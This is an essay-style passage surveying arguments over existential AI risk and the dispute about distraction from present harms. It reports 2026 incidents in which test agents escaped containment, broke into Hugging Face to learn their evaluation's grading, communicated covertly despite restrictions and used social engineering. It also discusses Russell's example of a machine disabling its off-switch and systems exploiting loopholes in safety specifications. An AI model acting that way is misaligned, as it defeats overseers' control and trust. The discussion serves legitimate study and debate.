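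That December Ng wrote that he had tried to get GPT-4 to kill everyone. He gave it a pretend function for starting a nuclear war, asked it to reduce carbon emissions, and told it that people were the main cause. GPT-4 never used the function, however he worded the request, and suggested measures such as a publicity campaign instead. The test could have gone the other way, so the result counts against the idea that an AI system will take every instruction as literally as the magic in "The Monkey's Paw" does. But OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to avoid harmful actions, and a few short exchanges provide little evidence about a system that pursues a goal through thousands of steps.

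When Ng asked how AI could lead to human extinction, Bengio answered that someone who would welcome rule by machines could give one the goal of preserving itself. It might then work out that people could switch it off. Bengio thought biological weapons were a prime candidate for its attack. Armies seldom use them because a germ may infect their own side, but that would not deter a machine. A machine that got rid of people would need robots to keep its power stations running, and Bengio admitted that robotics lagged well behind, though he expected advanced AI to speed it up.

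Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, objected that all AI disaster scenarios are long chains of "if-then contingencies", and that a failure at any point would prevent the disaster. If, for illustration, a disaster needs eight steps, each 70 percent likely once the earlier ones have happened, its probability is about 6 percent. Yampolskiy, who quotes Shermer, replies that there are countless ways to end up with a dangerous AI. Ten independent chains at 6 percent each would make at least one disaster about 46 percent likely. The total would be lower in practice because the chains are not independent; nearly all of them need the same highly capable machine. The arithmetic mostly shows that people can get a reassuring or a frightening answer by choosing how to divide the possibilities into steps and chains.

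### Whether progress is as fast as it looks

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who directed the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks people infer too much from seeing a machine perform a task. "The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions" (2017) gives the example of a program that labels a photograph as people playing Frisbee in a park. A person who could do this could also say what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far someone can throw one, and whether it is good to eat. The program could answer none of these questions, but onlookers assumed it had a person's general competence.

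Brooks also distrusted extrapolation. His example was the $400 iPod, whose storage doubled year after year until it reached 160 gigabytes in 2007. Ten more doublings would have given about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, when the iPhone with the most storage had 256. The doubling had stopped because few customers needed more.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued in "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think" (2021) that researchers keep mistaking success at a narrow task for a first step towards general intelligence. She repeated an old joke that this is like saying the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. She also blamed the names researchers choose. A program that scores well on a test called "reading comprehension" seems to comprehend what it reads, even if it has only picked up patterns in the questions.

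In a 2022 interview, LeCun said that a model trained only on text, however large it was, would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He believed that no text explained this because everyone knows it. He also gave a mathematical reason to doubt language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of sending the answer off course, and nothing later can bring it back, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is one in a thousand, that probability is 37 percent for 1,000 tokens and about 0.005 percent for 10,000.

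These claims depended on the state of the technology, and several now look wrong. Chatbots now answer Brooks's questions about the Frisbee and LeCun's about the table. LeCun's formula implies that an AI agent should almost never complete hours of work, yet Anthropic reported in 2026 that AI systems were doing about a quarter of its research and development with only high-level supervision. The formula assumes that mistakes can't be corrected, but an agent writing software can run the program, read the error message and try again. The formula better describes work in which the system gets no sign that it has made a mistake.

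LeCun still maintains his main claim that language models will not reach human-level intelligence. He thinks they lack a proper "world model", an internal way to predict how an action will change physical surroundings, and he left Meta in late 2025 to build systems that have one. A language model's correct answer about a table does not refute him, because a system might get it right without being able to plan in an unfamiliar room. Bengio replied to this kind of argument that safety depends on what a system can achieve, and that "true" intelligence is a distraction. He noted that AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at Go, already planned better than people within that game, and thought the missing breakthrough might combine such planning with GPT-4's knowledge.

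Even if LeCun is right about language models, that only delays the danger, and he is himself trying to build the more capable machines that would end the delay. His reassurance therefore depends on his view of how those machines would behave.

### Whether a capable machine would resist people

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in "Don't Fear the Terminator" (*Scientific American*, 2019) that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. Humans want to survive and to rise in a group because they descend from animals that competed to do both. Machines have no such ancestry, so LeCun and Zador argued that they will not have these wishes unless somebody builds them in.

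Russell answered in an online debate with LeCun the same year, with the example of a machine that scores one point for fetching coffee and nothing for anything else. There is a 1 percent chance that someone will switch the machine off on the way, and it has a button that would disable that person. Its expected score is 0.99 if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. A machine that maximises its score will therefore press the button, even without any instinct or emotion.

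LeCun replied that this could happen only if people were clever enough to build a superintelligent machine and stupid enough to give it such an objective without safeguards. A penalty of 0.02 points for pressing the button would fix this case, because pressing it would then be worth only 0.98. Russell argues more generally in *Human Compatible* that prohibitions work only against the methods their author thought of, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine with a reason to get round them will probably find another method.

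Brooks and Mitchell argue instead that a machine intelligent enough to pose this danger would understand people well enough to avoid it. Brooks thought it impossible for a program to be smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals without understanding the problems it was causing people. In the *New York Times* in 2019, Mitchell raised a similar objection to Russell's example of a climate machine that decides to remove carbon dioxide by eliminating the human race. She doubted that a system could be superintelligent in every other way yet lack common sense about what people want. Russell replied to Brooks that the machine might understand the harm to people, but would not treat the loss of something they value as a problem if its goal left that thing out.

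Ng's experiment suggests that Mitchell was right about knowledge, since GPT-4 had some idea that people would not want a nuclear war. It is harder to tell whether training reliably makes a system act on such knowledge in unfamiliar situations. LeCun's point about evolution is also weaker for language models than for the machines he had in mind in 2019, because language models learn from the writing of people, who evolved and fear death.

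Russell agrees with LeCun that engineers could build a machine that accepts being switched off, but he thinks it would need a different kind of objective. In an example from *Human Compatible*, a robot has a plan for its owner and thinks the plan's value to her is equally likely to be any number between −40 and +60.

| What the robot does | What happens | Expected value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
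| Carries out the plan at once | She gets the plan, good or bad | +10 |
| Switches itself off | Nothing | 0 |
| Explains the plan and lets her decide | 40% chance that she switches it off (0); 60% chance that she agrees (average +30) | +18 |

The robot does best to wait because its owner will stop the plan if it is bad for her. If the robot were certain that the plan was worth +10, waiting would gain nothing, and would be worse than acting if she might press the switch by mistake. The result therefore depends on the robot being uncertain and on the owner knowing her own interests fairly well. It shows, as LeCun claims, that intelligence does not inevitably lead a machine to resist being switched off. But developers do not train chatbots to maximise an owner's uncertain preferences, so the result offers little reassurance about present methods.

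### Whether engineers can solve the problem as they go

In May 2024 LeCun wrote that researchers needed at least the hint of a design for a machine smarter than a house cat before anybody worried urgently about controlling machines much smarter than people. He compared such worry to demanding, in 1925, a way to make transatlantic passenger jets safe. He argued that nobody could have done this before the jet engine existed, and that flying later became very safe through decades of careful engineering, without a magic recipe.

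Aviation is an encouraging example, but its engineers learned a great deal by studying the wreckage of crashes, finding the fault and changing the next aircraft. Bengio doubts that people would get many attempts with a superintelligent system. Such a system may also look for gaps in its own safety rules, which an aircraft does not do. Bengio describes a system with a main goal G and a safety specification S, presumably written in ordinary language, that only approximates what its developers mean. If the system can easily achieve G within every reasonable reading of S, there is no conflict. If it cannot, its search for a solution will tend to find readings that satisfy the words of S but defeat their purpose.

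Suppose a company tells an agent to reduce its tax bill without breaking the law. If the company has overpaid, the agent claims a refund. Once the ordinary savings run out, an agent that is better at optimising will find schemes that legislators never intended, as good tax lawyers would. LeCun has proposed systems that can choose only actions that satisfy built-in guardrails, but people would still have to write those guardrails.

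The most developed sceptical position is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet, but over decades, and their argument does not depend on what goals an AI has. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organisations then decide whether to use them and rearrange their work around them. Each stage can move only so fast. In a set of slides with the same title, Narayanan uses factory electrification as an example. Owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor, and most of the benefit came decades later, when they redesigned their factories around many small motors.

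In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published figures on AI adoption in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 percent in 2023 to about 12 percent in 2024. These figures are good evidence about jobs and productivity but much weaker evidence about loss of control, because a dangerous system could do harm from inside a laboratory before anyone else used it.

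In a separate argument about safety, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that control without alignment was possible, did not seem "particularly hard", and needed no scientific breakthroughs. Alignment changes the AI system itself, while control means safeguards outside it, such as limits on what it can access. If a bank requires a second signature on large payments, for example, a dishonest clerk cannot make one alone, even if the clerk is cleverer than the auditors.

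An AI might persuade people to approve its actions, so it matters how much better than people it could become at persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections. The blogger Scott Alexander, who had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, replied that evolution did not select for forecasting and is unlikely to have produced the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that biology does not fix human ability, because people also use tools, including AI. Their prediction therefore compares AI with trained teams that use software, which makes it hard to test against people working unaided.

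*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including the claims that control is enough without alignment and that society can set "speculative" risks aside as a category. The two camps also disagree about AI systems that improve themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a better design cannot remove obstacles outside the system, such as regulation and slow institutions, but they acknowledge in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement succeeds. *At a glance*, a list of their main essays, includes one from August 2026 titled "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". As the word "yet" indicates, this is another claim that depends on the state of the technology.

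According to a comment in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. This second-hand account leaves unclear how general the assistant would have to be, but few people in this dispute have named anything that would change their minds.

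### How a hypothesis came to look like a finding

In his 2023 letter, Ng recalled that Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking had warned about AI roughly a decade earlier, when deep learning was new. The new wave of fear felt similar to him, but it was more intense and had "buy-in from prominent scientists". Sceptics complain that famous names made a weakly supported hypothesis look like established science.

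Narayanan and Kapoor subtitled a July 2024 essay on the probability of extinction "How speculation gets laundered through pseudo-quantification". An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past journeys, but a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent has no such record. Taking the median of a thousand such guesses makes the result look like a measurement.

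In his survey, Yampolskiy writes of a "scientific consensus" on AI risk and compares those who reject it to people who deny climate change. As proof of this consensus, he cites open letters signed by thousands, including the 2015 letter, which asked only for research. Climate scientists reached agreement through measurements and models that others could check, and a list of signatures does not provide that kind of evidence. Yampolskiy concedes that the evidence is weaker for superintelligent systems, since they do not exist and nobody can test them.

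Bengio accepts part of this criticism, and wrote that surveys of experts are not enough to decide policy. But he thinks an expert's intuition contains information, as an economist's long-term forecast does, and that a serious argument deserves an answer even if nobody can quantify it. Sceptics appeal to prestige and headcounts too. LeCun has the same prize as Hinton and Bengio, and Oren Etzioni, another sceptical computer scientist, answered the warnings in 2016 with his own survey. Sceptics have also made much of their case in newspaper articles, interviews and social media posts, which are not peer reviewed.

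The complaint is strongest against people who claim too much certainty, but it does not show that the subject is unfit for research. Narayanan told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), that existential threats were among the "valid things to worry about" and that he was glad people were studying them.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic got past the limits meant to contain them and acted against real computer systems without specific authorisation. In the most prominent case, hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them, as Narayanan and Kapoor recount in AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026). METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, investigated in August and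 also concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand the scoring. Other OpenAI agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) adds a case in which an Anthropic agent manipulated people, a tactic known as social engineering, during a permitted cybersecurity test.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. METR scores each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task. Twenty-five cases involve both. The list does not show how often such behaviour occurs, since nobody knows how many runs passed without incident.

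The incidents greatly weaken the claim that loss of control is too remote to study. In 2009 sceptics could say that nobody had produced a system that showed the feared behaviour, but agents have since broken rules to reach a goal. The incidents do not show that capable machines want to dominate people or preserve themselves. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were seeking information about a test. This fits both LeCun's view that a wish for power does not come with intelligence and Russell's view that a machine can do harm without such a wish.

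Several commentators object to the word "rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* (2026) calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures other important issues. Archer (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, also rejects the word but accepts that the systems pose risks. Many cybersecurity specialists blame the companies for neglecting basic precautions, while AI safety researchers mostly see a failure of alignment that they expect to get worse as agents learn to hide their reasoning.

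Narayanan and Kapoor think both groups are partly right. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, so the incident supports their view that safeguards outside the system can work. But they admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. They also admit they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. This last concession is serious because a year earlier they had written that risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". They now say that control is not a solved problem and will keep up with more capable agents only if companies and governments invest in it.

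Sceptics still claim support for what they call the continuity hypothesis, that dangerous behaviour will become visible while it is fairly harmless, giving society time to respond. The agents of 2026 were bad at hiding their traces, and the public reacted fiercely. Brooks predicted something similar in 2017, when he wrote that the world would meet many less capable and merely annoying machines before it met a malevolent superintelligence. In LeCun's comparison with aviation, these incidents would be early crashes that engineers can learn from. The evidence is encouraging but one-sided, because people can count only the incidents they have noticed, and a more capable agent might be better at hiding its traces.

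Learning from incidents also requires that people can stop an agent once they notice it. Joshua Joseph, the chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, doubts that this will always be possible. In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says* (2026), he says someone would have to trace the harm to a particular agent, find the hardware it was running on and the person responsible, and have a way to force a shutdown. American authorities might be unable to stop an agent in a foreign data centre even if they knew where it was.

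## The dispute over distraction from present harms

The distraction claim is that focusing on advanced AI risk takes attention, money or political effort away from present harms, which are harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, surveillance, fraud and poor working conditions. A person can believe that AI could escape human control and still think that scientists talk about it too much. Most people who make the distraction claim work in AI ethics, which studies fairness, accountability and power in AI. They usually direct it at AI safety, which in this dispute means research on preventing harm from more advanced systems.

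The best-known version came from four researchers whose work the organisers of the March 2023 pause letter had cited in support. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, had warned that ever larger language models would repeat the prejudices in their training text, and that readers would mistake fluent output for understanding. Gebru's research institute, DAIR, published the four researchers' reply to the letter (DAIR 2023). They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as helping people tell AI-generated media from real media, which they had proposed themselves. But they complained that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, and listed three: companies exploit workers and take data to enrich a few owners, synthetic media spread prejudice and falsehood, and power is concentrating in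 a few hands.

"None" was too strong, since even *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, a critique on spinellis.gr, acknowledged that the letter identified job losses and misinformation among the risks. The four researchers had a better point about responsibility, which they wrote lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders" and is hidden by talk of powerful digital minds. For example, a bank whose software wrongly refuses someone a loan would much rather discuss the goals the software might one day have than its own decision to buy it.

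That June, *Nature* took up the claim in an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply to the one-sentence extinction statement, argues more narrowly that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. It argues that if the company heads who signed the statement really thought their current or next systems might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres at once.

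The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, made a different argument in "AI safety on whose terms?", published in *Science* in July 2023. Lazar wrote in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that they opposed a narrowly technical approach and wanted researchers to study AI together with the social systems around it. For example, the same diagnostic program is much more dangerous in a clinic that has dismissed its doctors than in one where a doctor checks every result. They were criticising how people study AI safety, and someone who takes extinction seriously could accept all of their criticism.

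### What the warnings might displace

Warnings about extinction might displace at least four things, and the claim that they distract from present harms could be true of some but not others.

| What might be displaced | What must be true for the claim to hold | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | People who hear about extinction hear less, or care less, about present harms | Concern about both rises together |
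| Research money | Funders would otherwise have paid for work on present harms | The money would otherwise have gone to something else |
| Careers | Researchers would otherwise have worked on present harms | They would otherwise have made AI more capable |
| Legislation | Lawmakers drop or weaken rules on present harms | Lawmakers pass both kinds of rule, or one law that covers both |

Warnings about extinction could draw attention away from AI's present harms in two ways. News space is limited, so a story about extinction may replace one about surveillance. Present harms may also seem minor by comparison. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) argues that misinformation and privacy hazards look inconsequential beside the end of humanity. But frightening stories could also make people more interested in AI generally. Even Noema's sceptical *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* concedes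 that discussing a rogue superintelligence draws the attention of policymakers and the public to AI safety, though it expresses concern that this may backfire. Survey experiments can measure which effect is larger.

Whether research on loss of control takes money from research on discrimination depends on the funder. A donor who funds the former because she fears extinction might otherwise have spent the money on preventing pandemics, in which case research on discrimination has lost nothing. But when a government agency has a fixed budget for "responsible AI", every grant it gives to one subject leaves less for the other.

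At a Stanford workshop in November 2023, Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, described how AI safety tries to attract people (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*). The field has its own online forums, prize competitions and a careers service called 80,000 Hours, and forecasts of rapid progress help to motivate recruits. Ahmed thought that researchers in AI ethics could learn from this.

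Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher at Anthropic, thinks the critics are wrong about which work competes with research on present harms. He wants to recruit researchers who are improving models, not those who already work on present harms. In an October 2025 keynote to language-model researchers, later published in an extended version as *Are large language models worth it?* (Carlini, 2025), he estimated that about 80 percent of the conference's papers were about making models better, while at most 20 percent had something to do with safety, or about 10 percent by a stricter count. On those figures, if an eighth of the researchers improving models switched to studying harm of any kind, research on harm would double by the stricter count. He also argues that researchers aren't interchangeable, since someone good at one problem may be useless at another.

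His own career fits this argument less well. Two or three years earlier, he had spent almost all his time on problems such as membership inference (finding out whether a particular record was in a model's training data), which matters for privacy today. He now spends about half his time on risks he would once have called science fiction. He has good reasons for the change, and some of his new work concerns software attacks that criminals could soon carry out. Still, his career shows that an able researcher can move from working on one kind of harm to the other.

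The critics fear that lawmakers will either ignore present harms or treat them as part of AI safety. Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, said in November 2023 that governments must address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities. Chen (2023) observed in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* that many people applauded Harris for mentioning current harms, but that her speech still tied policy firmly to the idea of "safe AI". A worker whose employer uses AI to watch her all day, for example, may want a right to refuse, which proof that the software is safe would not give her.

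Price and Connelly call it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. They also argue that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. They suggest the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a rough upper limit on the risk from a technology that might threaten the species. Both men had led the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, so the criticism in *Nature* was directed at their own field. Their rule is a good reason not to ignore extinction, but it does not help divide a limited budget, because the same argument applies to every disaster that people can't rule out.

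### Whether talk of extinction serves AI companies

Critics also suspect that the companies building AI benefit from frightening talk about it. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* asks what could appeal more to investors and future employees than a machine that might become superintelligent. A critic in Scientific American accuses company laboratories of misdirecting regulators towards imaginary scenarios. A company can promise to reduce the risk of extinction without changing its current products, but another critic points out in Undark that fixing present harms requires staff and money, and that the stock market had recently rewarded technology companies for laying off people who worked on privacy, security and ethics.

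Wiener published his warning in 1960, 55 years before OpenAI was founded, so the concern did not begin as marketing, though companies can still exploit it. The concern also helped to create some of the companies. DeepMind's founders helped plan the 2015 San Juan conference, and Elon Musk, who paid for the first large research programme on the subject, co-founded OpenAI later that year.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres try to explain why the people building the most advanced AI are so often the same people who fear it. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven connected ideologies. DAIR's *TESCREAL* lists all seven, including transhumanism, the wish to use technology to go beyond human limits; effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good for a given effort and has funded much AI safety work; and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. In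 their 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres trace the ideas behind the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task, to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that AGI developers keep many of that movement's prejudices and use words such as "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability.

This may be good history of some founders and donors, but it is weak evidence about whether advanced AI is dangerous. Wiener's argument about badly chosen purposes would be just as strong if a eugenicist had repeated it. The case for concern also doesn't depend on longtermism, since a disaster that killed everyone alive today would be terrible even to someone who gave no weight to future generations. Gebru and Torres end by urging researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety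 protocols, instead of a presumably all-knowing system. Hinton, Bengio and Russell came close to this position in October 2025 when they called for a prohibition on superintelligence, so the two sides now disagree mainly about the reasons not to build such a machine.

A more specific charge is that talk of extinction invites rules that favour large companies. In *AI Risks*, an October 2023 essay on Schneier on Security, the security specialist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that the regulations Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg supported would be expensive to comply with and so protect the leading companies from start-ups. A $2 million safety assessment, for instance, would take 0.02 percent of the annual revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, and 40 percent for one that earns $5 million. But any rule with a fixed cost has this effect, including the requirement to document training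 data that the "Stochastic Parrots" researchers want. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by exempting small developers. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic harm from AI, mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train.

Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported that bill, whereas OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the three scientists were serving the companies' interests. The company heads had willingly signed the 2023 extinction statement, which required nothing specific of them. There is therefore much more reason to suspect an executive who warns in general terms than a professor who asks for a binding limit.

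Critics also disagreed about which company gained. The critic at spinellis.gr thought the pause letter was aimed mainly at OpenAI and would give its rivals time to catch up. The Musk Foundation was the largest listed donor to the Future of Life Institute in 2021, giving about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Musk announced his own AI company four months after signing the letter. His motives were open to doubt, but if a pause would have harmed OpenAI, the leading developer, the letter was unlikely to be an advertisement for it.

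### Whose warnings people believed

Google dismissed Gebru in December 2020 in a dispute over the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, though the company said it had accepted her resignation. About two months later, it dismissed Mitchell, who had led its AI ethics team with Gebru. When Hinton left Google on good terms in 2023, newspapers around the world reported his warning. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, replied that many experts had been warning about the present risks of AI for years.

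The critics see a pattern in who those experts were. Schneier and Sanders observe that many leaders in AI ethics are women, people of colour or LGBTQ people, though they admit that nobody has taken a census. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Mitchell as saying that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". Hinton aggravated the dispute in May 2023 when he told CNN that the concerns of Gebru and her colleagues were not as existentially serious as his own. Meredith Whittaker, who had helped organise protests at Google and by then ran the messaging service Signal, said she was disappointed that he had not supported those women when they were taking real risks.

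Hinton and Gebru differed in too many ways for this comparison to show why journalists treated them differently. Hinton, a white man with a Turing Award, warned about extinction after ChatGPT had made AI front-page news. Gebru, a Black woman at an earlier stage of her career, warned about present harms and lost her job two years before ChatGPT came out. Other cases help to separate these causes. Bengio paid little attention when Krueger raised the danger of extinction as a student, so neither being a man nor talking about extinction was enough to get a hearing. Bengio already had his Turing Award when he spoke about justice and AI in 2019, but he got much less coverage than in 2023. Status and timing therefore explain a good deal, but they do not rule out prejudice, which also affects who acquires status.

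Some of the earlier warnings were also heeded, at least in part. In 2018 Gebru and Joy Buolamwini published a test of commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. Companies improved their programs, and Buolamwini testified to Congress. In 2020 Amazon, IBM and Microsoft stopped or restricted sales of face recognition to the police. Gebru and Buolamwini could persuade the industry with a measurement that anyone could check. But Gebru and Mitchell lost their jobs when they questioned language models, which Google was about to make central to its business.

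### The case that the concerns belong together

Some researchers rejected the division between near-term and long-term concerns before the public quarrel began. Writing in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who both worked on AI at Cambridge, called it a mistake and wanted more attention to the connections between the two. For example, if companies get used to releasing systems they can't explain, the habit may be hard to break when the systems become more powerful.

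Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued in 2020 that the words "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects will come, how certain they are, and how extreme. An existing model that helped a terrorist make a virus would be near-term in capability but extreme in impact. The gradual loss of privacy might take decades and need no new technology. Later developments support their analysis. Krueger now puts superintelligence about five years away, so a person can worry about it without caring about the distant future. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a small loss of control that caused present harm.

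In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed a practical way around the dispute. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who noticed that people often support the same rule for different reasons. For example, two legislators might both vote for a register where companies must report serious AI failures, one because the failures hurt poor people and the other because small failures may be early signs of large ones. Such an agreement may break down over details that depend on those reasons, such as whether companies must also report failures in internal tests that have not yet hurt anyone.

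Carlini compared the two groups to people protesting outside a coal power station. Those who live nearby complain about soot, those who live far away complain about climate change, and both face counter-protesters who want the power and don't care about the harm. He thinks the first two groups should be allies. He also discussed present harms, telling his audience about parents who were suing OpenAI because they believed ChatGPT had encouraged their 16-year-old son to kill himself. He reminded his listeners that he works for a company that sells language models. This gives him an interest in seeing its critics as potential allies, but he was asking for work that might show its products to be dangerous.

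The coal comparison also shows where an alliance might fail. Closing the power station would satisfy both groups, but a chimney filter would remove the soot and leave the carbon dioxide. Training a chatbot not to use racist language is like the filter, since it helps people now but has little effect on whether a much more capable system would obey them.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, went further at the Stanford workshop and drew a conclusion about inclusion from a mathematical argument for AI safety. He and Simon Zhuang had shown, under some assumptions, that a machine that optimises only some of the things a person values will eventually make that person arbitrarily badly off. This generalises Russell's argument, in which a machine that counts only the crops drains the river. Hadfield-Menell then replaced the one person with several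 who each value something different. In the farm example, a machine that serves only an owner who cares only about the crops gives them all 100 units of water. A family that lives by fishing downstream gets no benefit from the machine and also loses the river it had before.

According to this argument, developers who leave people out make the kind of mistake that AI safety researchers fear. Some audience members doubted that the argument applies neatly to real systems, because it assumes that the things people value are independent of one another. If the owner also needed healthy fish, for instance, serving her would partly protect the family.

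At least one critic has softened his position. In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that people should not let "the bugbear of existential risk" detract from more immediate harms. Carlini reports that Kapoor has since said publicly that he regrets the word "detract". Bender's position has changed less. In a 2025 book that Carlini quotes, she and Alex Hanna write that AI safety starts from concern about "fake scenarios", whereas work on current harms starts from civil and human rights.

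### Shared methods and real conflicts

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, is useful to both groups. A lender's program might never use an applicant's race but use her postcode as a substitute, and an advanced agent might behave well only when it detects a test. Someone who looks only at the outputs could miss either problem. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, mention discrimination and deception together as reasons for looking inside. They propose that AI safety should mean all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including bias and breaches of privacy, and that researchers should judge each project on its merits. Chen's worry about absorption applies to this proposal too, since putting all this research under one name does not guarantee each kind an equal share of the funding.

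Auditing can also serve both purposes if the auditor tests for both. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, suggest a single test that a model would pass only if it resisted attempts to get round its safeguards and treated different groups fairly. Making developers liable for the damage they cause would give them a reason to prevent both discrimination and loss of control. Liability is a weaker remedy for catastrophes, because no company could pay for the damage and nobody could sue after human extinction.

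Anthropic has used a safety method to include more people in choosing a model's rules. In the company's "constitutional" method, a language model judges possible answers by a written list of principles, and developers use its judgements to train the final model. Anthropic's researchers had written the earlier lists. At the Stanford workshop, Deep Ganguli described a project in which about 1,000 Americans voted on rules and proposed new ones, and the organisers kept those with enough support. A model trained on the public's list performed as well as one trained on the company's and showed slightly less social bias on a standard test. But the workshop's audience pointed out that keeping only popular rules may favour the majority, which is the opposite of what many critics want.

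In other cases the two groups want incompatible things. Carlini gives the example of a proposal to make every computer chip report its calculations to a government authority, so that nobody could secretly train a dangerous model. Someone who expects extinction might think this a minor sacrifice, while someone who fears surveillance would see it as a present harm on an enormous scale. Similarly, the "Stochastic Parrots" researchers want companies to publish the designs of their models, while people who think a model could help to make weapons may want the same information kept secret. Limits on selling advanced chips to China can also look like a safety measure, but Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* warns that escalating tension between the two countries may add to existential risk as much as reduce it.

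Carlini believes such conflicts lie mostly in the future, because companies and governments are still so far from acting sensibly that almost any progress helps everyone. He also accepts that the right division of effort depends on how much language models are expected to improve. If he knew they would barely improve, he would advise researchers not to work on the more speculative risks.

### How separate the two research communities are

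In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh examined what researchers publish under the name of AI safety. They were concerned that associating the field with extinction could exclude people who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public, and make those who doubt the danger resist safety measures. On 1 November 2023, they searched two large databases of academic papers for work that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following references from 11 influential papers. After reading the abstracts and then the full texts, they kept 383.

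Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight groups by type of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as a blurred photograph that an image classifier gets wrong. Other groups covered attacks on AI systems, poor monitoring and robots that explore unsafely. The smallest group, "undesirable behaviour", contained the few papers that directly discussed existential risk. They concluded that AI safety continues the older tradition of making aircraft, medicines and software safe, and said they did not mean to diminish concern about extinction.

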